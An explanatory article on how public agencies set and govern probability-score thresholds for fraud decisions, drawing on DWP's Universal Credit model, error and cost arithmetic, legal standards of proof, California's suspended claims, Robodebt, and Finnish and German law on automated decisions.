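# Governing automated decisions triggered by probability scores

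## What is a decision triggered by a probability score?

A decision is triggered by a probability score when an organisation uses a statistical model to estimate how likely something is to be true in an individual case, and takes a set action if the estimate reaches a chosen value. For example, a bank holds a payment because a model rates it as likely fraud. Tax offices choose returns to inspect in the same way, and benefit agencies and police forces choose people to check. The score is the model's numerical output for one case, read as a likelihood or as a ranking of risk. The threshold is the score at or above which the organisation acts, and the triggered action is what it then does, such as a check, a payment hold, a refusal or a report to the authorities.

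Most of these models are built with machine learning, in which software finds patterns associated with each outcome in past cases with recorded outcomes, then applies them to new cases. The organisations that use these models run largely on written rules. Courts, auditors and the public expect these organisations to decide the same case the same way each time, give reasons, and be able to show who authorised what. Basing decisions on a likelihood fits awkwardly with these rules and expectations.

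### One request, from data to appeal

In the United Kingdom, a person who claims Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to cover bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. DWP began using a machine-learning model on these requests in May 2022, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a DWP transparency record from December 2025, explains how the model works.

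Suppose someone has just lost a job and asks for a £500 advance. The Universal Credit system passes the claim's data to the model in real time. DWP trained the model on the characteristics of earlier claims and the outcomes of earlier requests. The model returns one number, which DWP lists as "Probability of UC Advance being fraudulent", and the department uses it to decide whether to treat the request as high risk. The threshold for high risk is not public. The record omits it, and DWP used the law enforcement exemption in section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act to withhold the model's architecture, its training data and the number of requests it scores.

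A request that scores below the threshold is typically paid the same day, unless another fraud control catches it. When a request scores above the threshold, a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance before any money is paid. The employee does not see the score, and does not know that a model sent the case, because DWP mixes the high-risk requests with a control group. For requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved, the median delay was one day, according to the fairness assessment that DWP had published in July under the same title, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

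A claimant who is refused an advance can ask again, and their Universal Credit claim continues because DWP decides entitlement separately. They can also appeal through the ordinary route, since there is no special process for the model. The appeal covers the employee's decision but not the score that sent the request to that employee, and an employee who never saw the score is unlikely to be able to explain it.

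Staff reject few requests at the end of this chain, and the direct savings are small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's top civil servant to Parliament's spending committee, Schofield (2025) reports that staff rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. This saved less than £5 million directly, or at most about £700 a request. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud indirectly.

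DWP's score triggers a mild action, a second look by a person, but a fraud score can also trigger a harsher one. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of how AI products can harm people when their performance does not suit the task, describes a commercial tool called Fraud Detect that estimates the likelihood of fraud in applications for American benefits such as unemployment insurance and Medicaid. It uses credit reports, housing records and social media as well as administrative data, and it automatically denies or suspends the applications it classes as fraudulent. An honest applicant with a high score waits a day under DWP's system but loses the benefit, at least for a time, under Fraud Detect.

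### Rules about facts and rules about scores

Benefit law has many fixed cut-offs, and most of them concern facts. *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013* (2013) set a capital limit of £16,000 for both single claimants and couples. In California, a hearing decision reproduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) applied a similar rule to CalFresh, the state's food benefit. For the year from October 2019, a one-person household with gross income above $1,354 a month was ineligible unless it was in an excepted group, such as households with an elderly or disabled member.

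The rules "income above $1,354 ends the benefit" and "a score above 0.7 suspends payment" are equally fixed, and a computer can apply either without discretion. But claimants can check only the income rule for themselves. They can compare their payslip with the limit, both before applying and after a refusal. Even if they know the 0.7 threshold and every fact about their own claim, they cannot tell which side of the threshold they are on, because only the model turns those facts into a score.

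Outside scrutiny only partly helps claimants. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK after Brexit, looked into concerns that the DWP model disadvantaged certain nationalities. The IMA reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it had visited the department, seen classified information, and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. It closed the inquiry but could not publish the details. This gives claimants some reassurance, but they still cannot check their individual scores.

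The other difference is that a score rule can change while its wording stays the same. DWP retrains its model when performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities, and in July 2025 it announced that it would do so. After retraining, a claim with the same facts may get a different score. This would be like leaving "£16,000" in the capital rule but changing what counts as capital.

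Secrecy and complexity are separate problems, and some scores have neither. An official risk profile for Dutch student grants, which *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) sets out in full, multiplied a factor for type of education by the sum of two others. One of those depended on the student's age and distance from the parental home, the other on age alone. A score from 80 to 180 put a student in the top risk category. If two students' other factors each add up to 70, the one in higher professional education (factor 1.0) scores 70 and falls in the second category, while the one at the lowest levels of vocational education (factor 1.2) scores 84 and falls in the top category. Anyone with the tables could calculate these scores. The definition of a score also has to allow for rankings, because a score such as 84 ranks a student's risk without giving a probability.

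Legal theory has older terms for part of this. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers set a rule's content in advance, for example that capital above £16,000 disqualifies a claimant. A standard's content is decided afterwards, as when an official must judge whether a claimant had "enough to live on". Rules take more effort to create, while standards take more effort to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever later judges what they did. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to what they are about to do.

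On this test a score rule is a rule, since the model and the threshold both exist before the claim comes in. It is still a rule if it is complex, because Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question from whether its content is set beforehand or afterwards. But the claimant gets little of the benefit that justifies the cost of making a rule. The agency pays to build and test the model, as a lawmaker pays to draft a rule, yet the claimant's uncertainty is closer to that under a standard, and there is no wording to argue over as there would be with a standard.

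Kaplow's article also deals with over-inclusion, which means that any rule catches some cases its purpose does not cover. A capital limit perhaps ought not to catch a person with £16,100 and an urgent debt, but that person does have £16,100. An honest claimant with a score of 0.75 is caught because of a false suspicion.

Institutions want their rules to provide repeatability, notice, reasons and traceable authority. Repeatability is easy for score rules, because a model that nobody has retrained gives the same output for the same inputs, while two officials may decide the same case differently. Score rules do worst on notice, for the reasons above. The reasons they provide are also thin. A person can use a payslip to contest "your income was $1,500 and the limit is $1,354", but "your claim resembles claims that turned out to be fraudulent" leaves little to contest. The California decision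 cites the numbered section that makes the household ineligible, the handbook section that holds the dollar figure, and the federal department that issues the standard. A figure of 0.7 in a software setting has no such traceable authority unless somebody deliberately provides it.

Berman (2018), in *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines*, argues that accuracy is not enough, even for a hypothetical model that is right 99% of the time, because the rule of law also lets people plan their affairs, limits arbitrary power and makes government legitimate. Opaque models make it harder for people to plan. Their errors, she argues, are in a sense arbitrary even when rare, because the models rest on correlations and not on causes. She places decisions on a continuum. Predictions suit decisions where officials already have wide discretion and a false positive does modest harm, but become a threat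 where law tightly constrains the decision and errors do serious harm. Berman writes about policing and national security, but the continuum applies elsewhere too. Choosing which advance requests to look at twice is near the discretionary, low-harm end, while stopping a benefit to which someone is legally entitled is near the opposite end.

### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

The number of false positives, unlike the harm each one does, is a matter of arithmetic. For example, an agency might have 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the suspected fact is true, is then 2%. The agency has one model and is considering two thresholds, a lower one (A) and a higher one (B).

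| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,400 | 800 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 600 | 1,200 |
| Honest claims flagged (false positives) | 4,900 | 980 |
| All claims flagged | 6,300 | 1,780 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 45% |

A false positive is a case that the agency flags although the suspected fact is untrue, and a false negative is a case that it does not flag although the fact is true. Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. B's shorter list includes 3,920 fewer honest claimants than A's but misses 600 more frauds. Only a better model would reduce both errors.

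Even at the stricter threshold, B, more than half of the flagged claims are honest. This surprises people because the model flags only 1% of honest claims at B and catches 40% of frauds, but 1% of 98,000 honest claims is still 980 people's claims wrongly flagged. The share of flags that are right also depends on the base rate. If threshold A still caught 70% of frauds and flagged 5% of honest claims, but the base rate fell to 0.2%, the agency would catch 140 frauds and flag 4,990 honest claims, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. At a base rate of 10%, 61% would be right. If a supplier quotes how often the model catches fraud but not the base rate, a wrongly flagged person can't work out how likely a flag is to be wrong.

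Real agencies often do not know their base rate. Schofield told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent, and infers the level from wider statistics. For 2024-25, the department estimated fraud and error on advances at between zero and £60 million, or up to 7.5% of the money advanced. Figures for the benefit as a whole are firmer, but they measure the share of spending lost to fraud, whereas the base rate is the share of cases that are fraudulent. NAO's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives DWP's estimate that fraud accounted for 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, which could come from a few large frauds or many small ones.

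The department does check its model against a random sample, which includes some low-scoring requests so that staff can look for false negatives. Using this comparison, DWP found the model 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent advances. If the sample mirrors all requests, the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent is 2.9 times the base rate. With a base rate of 2%, about 6% of flags would be right, and with 7%, about 20% would be. In the invented example, threshold A does eleven times better than chance. Such a multiple is decent evidence that the model beats random selection, but it doesn't show how many of the people flagged are honest.

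A model is calibrated when its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so about 30% of the claims it scores at 0.3 turn out to be fraudulent. A model can rank claims correctly without being calibrated. If a model doubles every likelihood, for example, claims with a true 15% chance of fraud get a score of 0.3, but all the claims stay in the right order. An agency that only wanted the riskiest thousand claims would not notice the fault, but one that read the scores as probabilities would be badly misled. A model can also lose its calibration over time. If fraud halves after the developers train the model, its scores will tend to be too high, even though it still separates suspicious claims from ordinary ones as well as before.

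### The threshold that costs least

Neither A nor B is the better threshold until somebody says what the errors cost. Take a claim with a score of *p*, and assume the score is calibrated, so that *p* really is the chance of fraud. If the agency acts, it makes an error only when the claim is honest, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. If it does nothing, it makes an error only when the claim is fraudulent, and the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a false negative. Acting is the cheaper course once the second quantity exceeds the first, which happens when *p* is greater than

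cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the usual reference for the formula. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so doubling both does not change it.

If a missed fraud costs £900 and a wrongful suspension costs £300, the threshold for suspending is 300 ÷ 1,200, or 0.25. At that score, three in four claims are honest, so the agency would be suspending people who are probably innocent. The formula allows this because three wrongful suspensions cost the same as one missed fraud. Anyone who finds that unacceptable thinks £300 is too low a cost for a wrongful suspension, and isn't disputing the algebra.

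If the action is a check costing £50, the threshold drops to 50 ÷ 950, or about 0.05. The agency also pays for checks on fraudulent claims, which raises the threshold to 0.056. These figures assume that a check always finds the fraud. A check that found only half the fraud would need a score of about 0.11 to pay for itself.

The formula is easy to get slightly wrong. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, assigns a cost of 1 to labelling a good borrower bad and a cost of 5 to labelling a bad borrower good. It gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, the ratio of the two costs, but the correct threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. The same passage correctly states that an analyst can calculate the threshold from the costs alone only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful.

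With prices attached, the choice between A and B looks like this:

| Cost of errors | Threshold A | Threshold B | No action at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is suspension (£300 per false positive) | £2,010,000 | £1,374,000 | £1,800,000 |
| Action is a check (£50 per false positive) | £785,000 | £1,129,000 | £1,800,000 |

Threshold B costs less for suspensions, but threshold A costs less for checks. Suspending claims at threshold A is worse than having no model, because it does £1.47 million of harm to honest claimants to stop £1.26 million of fraud. The better threshold depends on the action because of the 4,520 claims that A flags and B does not. Of these, 600 (about 13%) are fraudulent, which is well above the 5% needed to justify a check but well below the 25% needed to justify a suspension.

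So a threshold is specific to the action it triggers. If an agency tunes a threshold for sending cases to a review queue and later uses it to stop payments, the agency has changed the decision, even though the model and the threshold are the same. *AI Mismatches* makes the related point that automatically denying public benefits requires excellent performance, which is hard for Fraud Detect to reach because its data are less reliable.

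Setting the threshold also requires a judgement about harm. The cost of a missed fraudulent claim is fairly easy to estimate. The letter to the committee cites an earlier NAO estimate of around 100,000 fraudulent advance claims worth £100 million to £150 million, or £1,000 to £1,500 each. The cost of a wrongful suspension covers late rent, borrowing and distress, and it falls on someone other than the agency that sets the threshold. In the example, threshold A becomes cheaper than B for suspensions if the agency puts the cost of a wrongful suspension below about £138. An agency that counts only its own administrative costs could easily reach a figure that low.

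This reasoning depends on the scores being calibrated. If an agency uses the model whose scores are double the true probabilities and suspends claims at 0.25, it will suspend claims with a chance of fraud as low as one in eight. Suspending a claim that scores 0.25 then causes an expected £262.50 of harm to honest people and saves an expected £112.50.

### Likelihood and capacity

Many thresholds are set by capacity rather than costs. If an agency has staff for 1,780 reviews, it reviews the 1,780 cases with the highest scores, and the lowest of those scores is the threshold. The NAO's 2026 report states that no level of benefit fraud and error is acceptable, but that the resources for reducing it are finite.

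A threshold set by likelihood stays the same however many claims it sends to review, while one set by capacity changes with the number of claims. If claims double and staffing does not, the score needed to trigger a review rises, and a claim that would have been reviewed in March goes unreviewed in April. In a quiet month, staff review even claims that are almost certainly honest. This adds to what claimants cannot know in advance, because the outcome now depends on who else applied.

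Capacity rules have the technical advantage of needing only a good ranking, not calibrated scores. They still depend on a judgement about harm, because somebody decided how many reviewers to hire. In the example, going from B's list to A's would take 4,520 more checks, costing £226,000, and would stop £540,000 of fraud. An agency that stays at B because it lacks staff is in effect putting a lower value on stopping fraud than it says it does. Capacity also limits only those actions that need a person. A computer can suspend 6,300 claims as easily as 1,780, so the limit on automated actions has to come from the likelihood threshold or from an alert cap, a deliberate limit on how many cases may be flagged whatever their scores.

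*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud in which analysts are scarce, compares several such rules as the model's scores get worse. While the scores were good, losses were lowest under a rule that sent payments scoring above a threshold to analysts and refused those with the very highest scores. The rules failed once ranking quality fell below about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scores bunched at the top of the range, and a threshold cannot separate cases that share a score. One rule raised its threshold as the analysts' queue grew, until the threshold hit a ceiling of 0.999. Every payment scoring above that became an alert regardless of the queue, 99% of the alerts expired, and at most 0.5% of the victims' money was caught before the payments settled. A version that used ranks instead of probabilities lasted longer but failed in a similar way.

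The rule with outright refusals failed differently, by blocking honest customers. It made 1,954 false blocks at one level of degradation and 423,000 at the worst, where the harm was about 24 million Brazilian reais and the best policy in the simulation was to let every payment through. This failure appears only when the total includes the harm to blocked customers as well as fraud losses. At the milder level, the refusing rule did slightly better than the rank-based one, 0.607 to 0.624 (lower is better), using the simulation's assumed weight for that harm. With the weight doubled, the figures were 0.640 and 0.633, a difference too small to rank the two rules from three runs.

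## Can a likelihood stand in for a proven fact?

Courts also have to act without certainty, and standards of proof set how sure they must be. In the United States, police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest them. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, and a criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. These standards look like thresholds. If they are only thresholds, a high enough fraud score could replace a finding of fact, and an agency could demand repayment on the score alone.

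### The percentages judges give

In a 1981 questionnaire, the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff asked all American federal judges, including retired ones, to rank nine legal phrases and give the certainty each requires as a percentage. The form was completed by 195 judges, and between 153 and 175 gave a percentage for any given phrase. McCauliff published the results in 1982. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (2016) covers a later survey of 124 judges, taken between 2007 and 2012, and *Legal standards of proof form a six-tier calibrated hierarchy* (2026) reproduces the survey's averages.

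| Standard | Typical use | McCauliff's average | Later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief police stop | 29.6% | 42.1% |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 44.5% | 49.7% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Ordinary civil claim | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.3% | 90.1% |

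The averages rose in the expected order, but individual judges disagreed widely. In McCauliff's survey, answers for probable cause ran from 10% to 90%, with 78 judges below 50%, 52 at exactly 50% and 36 above. For beyond reasonable doubt, 21 of 171 judges answered 100%, which hardly any evidence could meet. In the later survey, answers varied most for reasonable suspicion, the standard closest to what an agency needs when it opens an investigation. The standard deviation was 22.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for preponderance.

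The averages roughly fit the formula from the previous section. If a wrong decision for either side is equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* traces the usual figure of 0.90 to this ten-to-one ratio, which comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court reasoned similarly but without numbers, treating the standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of error between the two sides.

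### Why courts avoid the numbers

Judges seldom use such figures in court. When the researcher Rita Simon asked judges about using percentages in trials, almost all of them rejected the idea. Judges who objected to McCauliff's questionnaire mostly complained that proof is a qualitative judgement. Some added that percentages are mechanical, or that their meaning changes with the context.

A numerical threshold for conviction would also make the tolerated error explicit. If jurors may convict when the probability of guilt is 90%, they may do so even though one in ten defendants facing equally strong evidence is innocent. The Supreme Court warned in *In re Winship* (1970) that criminal law loses moral force if people doubt whether courts are condemning the innocent.

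Witnesses sometimes state their certainty as a number. In *In re As.H.*, a case described in *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, a court found a juvenile guilty of robbery on the word of an eyewitness whose certainty was "seven or eight". An appeal court in Washington, D.C., reversed the finding by two votes to one, relying partly on a 1971 study in which judges had put proof beyond reasonable doubt above 70 to 80%.

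England's Court of Appeal criticised the use of probability calculations in *Re A*, a 2018 family case. Hunt, a mathematician, and Mostyn, a High Court judge, defend them in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (2019). They don't think courts need such calculations to find facts well, but argue that the laws of probability keep findings coherent and help to avoid unjust contradictions. Ignoring those laws can lead to errors in fraud cases, because fraud requires both a false statement and an intention to deceive. If there is a 70% chance that a statement was false, and a 70% chance that it was deliberate if false, each finding passes the balance of probabilities, but the chance of fraud is only 49%.

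### The gatecrasher

The best-known argument against treating proof as a probability comes from the philosopher Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*. In his example, 1,000 people are in the seats at a rodeo, and everyone agrees that only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. If proof on the balance of probabilities requires only a probability above 0.5, the organisers can recover the admission fee from A.

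They can also recover the fee from the other 999, because the evidence against each of them is the same. They would then collect 1,000 fees when only 501 people owe one. The problem remains at higher probabilities. If only 100 people had paid, the probability that any given person had not paid would be 0.9, and those 100 would still lose their cases.

Courts are typically reluctant to base a finding on statistics alone, yet they readily accept other evidence that is no more reliable. Philosophers call this the proof paradox. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two versions of a bus accident. In the first, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as one of the Blue Bus Company's. In the second, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will typically base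 a finding on the witness but not on the market share, although the chance of error is 30% either way.

Courts have disagreed. Maine's highest court ruled in 1902 that a plaintiff needs more than a majority of chances. But in *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan appeal court ruled against the rental company Hertz over damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, where the evidence was that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

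### Three replies, and a fraud score of 0.9

Suppose a benefit agency's calibrated model gives each of two claims a 0.9 probability of fraud. This is far above the balance of probabilities and about the level judges associate with proof beyond reasonable doubt. The first claim scores high because the claimant is young, rents a room and lives in a district with a lot of past fraud. The second scores high because its bank account also appears on forty claims in other names.

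The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence against a person must have an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness reports a blue bus because a blue bus was there, whereas the company's market share would be the same whichever bus caused the accident. The shared account is good evidence on this test because collecting several payments in one account is part of how such a fraud works. The claimant's age and district are not, because the fraud did not cause them. It is hard, though, to say which connections are appropriate. Poverty may push some people towards fraud, so a poor district has some causal connection to it, but few people would accept an address as proof.

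Enoch, Spectre and Fisher propose a condition called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. (Statisticians use the same word for the share of true cases that a test catches.) Before seeing the result, someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket does not know that it has lost, because they would believe it had lost even if it had won. Someone who checks the numbers in a newspaper does know, even if the chance of a misprint is also one in a million, because the paper would probably have printed the ticket's numbers if it had won.

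The profile claim fails this test because an honest claimant would have had the same age, home and district, and therefore the same score. The shared-account claim passes because an honest claimant's account would probably not have appeared on forty other claims. The agency can't distinguish the two claims by score alone, so it has to know which inputs produced the score and whether they would have been different for an honest claimant.

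Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value knowledge for its own sake, which they later call fetishism in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* Their legal argument is about incentives. A penalty based on age and district falls on people whether or not they cheat, so it gives them no reason to be honest. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a condition called safety, roughly that the belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their sensitivity account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. The profile claim does badly on either condition, though, because one in ten claimants with the same score is honest.

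The legal theorist Frederick Schauer doubts that individual evidence is special. In *Statistical evidence and the problem of specification*, he asks why courts accept imperfect eyewitnesses but refuse statistics that are more likely to be right. In an earlier book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argued that all evidence relies on generalisations. A court believes a witness who stood close by in good light because people in that position are usually right. Ross, in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, also notes that eyewitness evidence can be assessed statistically. On this view, a score of 0.9 is better evidence than a witness who is right 70% of the time, whether the score counts as individual or statistical evidence.

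Schauer's argument works well against a ban on statistics, but it does not show that a score is sufficient. For example, 100 claims might share the recorded details that lead to a score of 0.9, and 90 of them might be fraudulent. If the agency then obtained bank records, it might find that the ten honest claimants had used their accounts for years, while the other 90 had opened theirs that week. A model that included account age could give the ten a score near zero. Both models would be calibrated. The first score was correct for the group of claims with the same recorded details, but it did not reflect information the agency had yet to obtain. Philosophers call the choice of group the reference class problem, and Enoch and colleagues deliberately set it aside.

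### A reason to investigate, or a ground for a sanction

All three replies allow the agency to investigate both claims. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can make an action rational without establishing a fact. For instance, a deli's poor record is a good enough reason to avoid its sandwiches. Reasonable suspicion in law is similar. Both survey averages for it are below 50%, so an officer may lawfully stop people even if most of them have done nothing wrong.

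An investigation can also produce the evidence the score lacks. Payslips and bank statements would look different if the claimant had been honest, so they pass the sensitivity test even when the score that prompted the request does not. Unlike an investigation, a sanction such as a penalty or a debt is justified only if the suspected fact is true. A score can reasonably determine which claims an official examines, but the outcome should depend on what the official finds.

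Whether an action counts as an investigation depends on its effects, not on what the agency calls it. Stopping a claimant's benefit "pending review" can leave them unable to pay the rent, just as refusing the claim would. It also depends on what the agency does if the claimant does not reply. An agency that then asks the bank or the employer is still investigating, but one that treats silence as confirmation is using its original suspicion as proof.

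### California's suspended claims

During the pandemic the US government extended unemployment benefits to self-employed people, who had no employer to confirm their claims, and fraud rose sharply. In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired Pondera, a company owned by Thomson Reuters, to screen nearly ten million existing claims. According to *The 2022-23 Budget*, a report by the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, EDD used Pondera's fraud scores to suspend 1.1 million claims without notice. Claimants had to verify their identity through ID.me, a service that compares a person's face with their documents, or EDD would close their accounts permanently. At least 600,000 of the suspended claims were legitimate.

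So at most 45% of the flags were right, which is close to the judges' average for probable cause but below the balance of probabilities. That is a reasonable basis for asking 1.1 million people to verify their identity, but a poor one for stopping their income before they had done so. EDD had a reason to act quickly, because money paid to fraudsters is hard to recover. But from July 2021 it took the opposite approach to another kind of check, paying benefits while claimants waited for eligibility interviews.

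The other 500,000 claims were not necessarily fraudulent. *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, in the Pacific Coast Business Times, gives early figures as of 18 February 2021. EDD had suspended 1.4 million claims and told 1.1 million people to verify their identity. About 409,000 had done so, about 454,000 had never opened the email, and 71,000 had given up or could not complete the process. Only 67,000 claims, about 6% of the 1.1 million, were known or suspected frauds.

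The Legislative Analyst's Office also criticised EDD for counting a claim in the regular state programme as fraudulent if the worker did not confirm their identity when asked. Some of these workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to log in, and others may have given up after trying to send documents. EDD estimated fraud in that programme at $1.3 billion, but the office thought the true figure could be as low as $100 million. Because of this error, software later trained on such records would partly learn to predict who does not respond to an identity request.

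The office recommended that the legislature reject further contracts for the screening tool. The Employment Development Department (EDD) kept using it, and the department's *Fraud Tools Assessment Annual Report* lists the Thomson Reuters product alongside EDD's own screening criteria. California let people clear themselves of suspicion before it permanently closed their claims, whereas Michigan's automated system issued findings of fraud outright.

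### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used division, rather than a fraud score or statistical model, to check the income that benefit recipients had reported. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

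Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. If the tax record shows only the yearly total of A$26,000, averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. The person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The same calculation would have been accurate for someone with a steady wage.

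The mismatch triggered an automatic letter asking the person to confirm or correct their income. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), if the person sent nothing, or not enough, the system assumed that the averaged figures were right and calculated a debt from them. People often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The government had averaged incomes before but, according to the Australian law journal LSJ, relatively rarely and usually by agreement.

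Deanna Amato's case shows how little checking it took to correct a debt. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the benefits agency, Centrelink, sent eight letters to an address she had left. She was no longer on benefits, so she had no duty to update her address. When she did not reply, Centrelink raised a debt of A$2,754, including a 10% penalty, and took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she went to court, Centrelink used its existing powers to ask her former employer and her bank for her actual earnings, and found that she had been overpaid A$1.48.

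The system was right that Amato had been overpaid. A model that gave her a 0.99 chance of having been overpaid would also have been right, but it would have supported the debt no better, because a debt needs an amount and a likelihood of overpayment does not supply one. According to the court's order, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*, the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that Amato owed the amount claimed, because there was "no probative material" to support the assumption of equal fortnightly income.

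The government conceded her case in November 2019, but a tribunal had already rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by May 2017. In the 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. His declarations covered only debts for which the government had relied solely on tax data and had no other evidence that the person's income was steady.

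A royal commission later found that people were traumatised "on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's documents helped to reopen the case. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach replaced the 2021 settlement of A$112 million with a further one of up to A$548.5 million. This includes A$475 million in compensation, for which about 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

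Neither settlement pays anything to people whose debts the government calculated from payslips or bank statements they sent in reply to a Robodebt letter. Murphy thought their claims would probably fail at trial, though no court has ruled on them after a full trial. In their cases, the averaged figure had only prompted the inquiry, and the debt was based on what they had actually earned.

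## Where does the law allow scores, and where does it demand fixed rules?

European law allows scores more freely for choosing which cases to examine than for deciding them. Finland and Germany let a computer decide alone only where the case or the law leaves nothing to weigh up. German tax offices may use automated risk ratings to pick returns for checking, but the ratings do not set the tax. The EU's highest court lets authorities screen air passengers by computer if people have fixed the criteria beforehand. Anti-money-laundering law is looser than any of these. It specifies what banks must find out about their customers but largely lets them choose how.

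### Decisions a computer may take alone

Finnish agencies issued automated decisions for years before a general law covered them, and this raised a constitutional problem. Finland's constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and anyone wronged by an unlawful act can seek damages and the official's punishment. If a program issues a decision that no official has read, it is hard to say who is responsible for it.

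A reform that took effect on 1 May 2023 dealt with this by adding a chapter to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003). An authority may now let a computer conclude a case if nothing in it needs case-specific consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The computer must follow processing rules that the authority drew up beforehand and based on the applicable law.

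Officials are therefore held responsible at an earlier stage, when they write and approve the rules. The authority must adopt a formal deployment decision for the system. It must tell the recipient of each automated decision that a computer resolved the case and where to find the deployment decision. Unlike an ordinary decision, an automated one need not name an official who can give more information. Recipients can ask for a correction free of charge, and a computer may not resolve that request. The authority may omit this safeguard only when it grants what the person asked for and nobody else is affected.

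Finnish agencies have kept learning models out of automated decisions. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, does not use learning AI in them. The patent and registration office, PRH, bases them on legislation or settled practice. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions at all.

Refusing claims because of a fraud score would be hard to justify under the Finnish law. Suppose a benefit agency freezes its model and instructs the computer to refuse every claim scoring 0.7 or more. This is a fixed rule, but the agency could not derive it from benefit law, which bases entitlement on facts such as income and savings, not on resemblance to earlier fraudsters. Deciding whether a particular claimant lied also seems to need the case-specific consideration that the act reserves for officials. But the new chapter covers only decisions that conclude a case, so it does not stop the agency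 from using the score to choose which claims an official reads.

Since January 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, such as whether to waive a fee. It has a margin of assessment when it applies a term that courts leave largely to its judgement, such as a candidate's suitability for a post. So a computer may charge a fee fixed by statute if a law authorises the automation, but it may not decide alone whether to waive that fee.

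Section 35a leaves a gap that matters for scores, because its test is whether the law gives the authority a choice, regardless of how certain the facts are. For example, a statute might require an agency to withdraw a benefit from anyone who concealed income. The agency would have no discretion, but it could still be guessing about the concealment, and the wording of section 35a does not rule out using a score to make that guess. The claimant's protection must therefore come from the law that authorises the automation and from section 24 of the same act, which requires the authority to investigate the facts and to consider relevant details the claimant provides that the automated procedure would miss.

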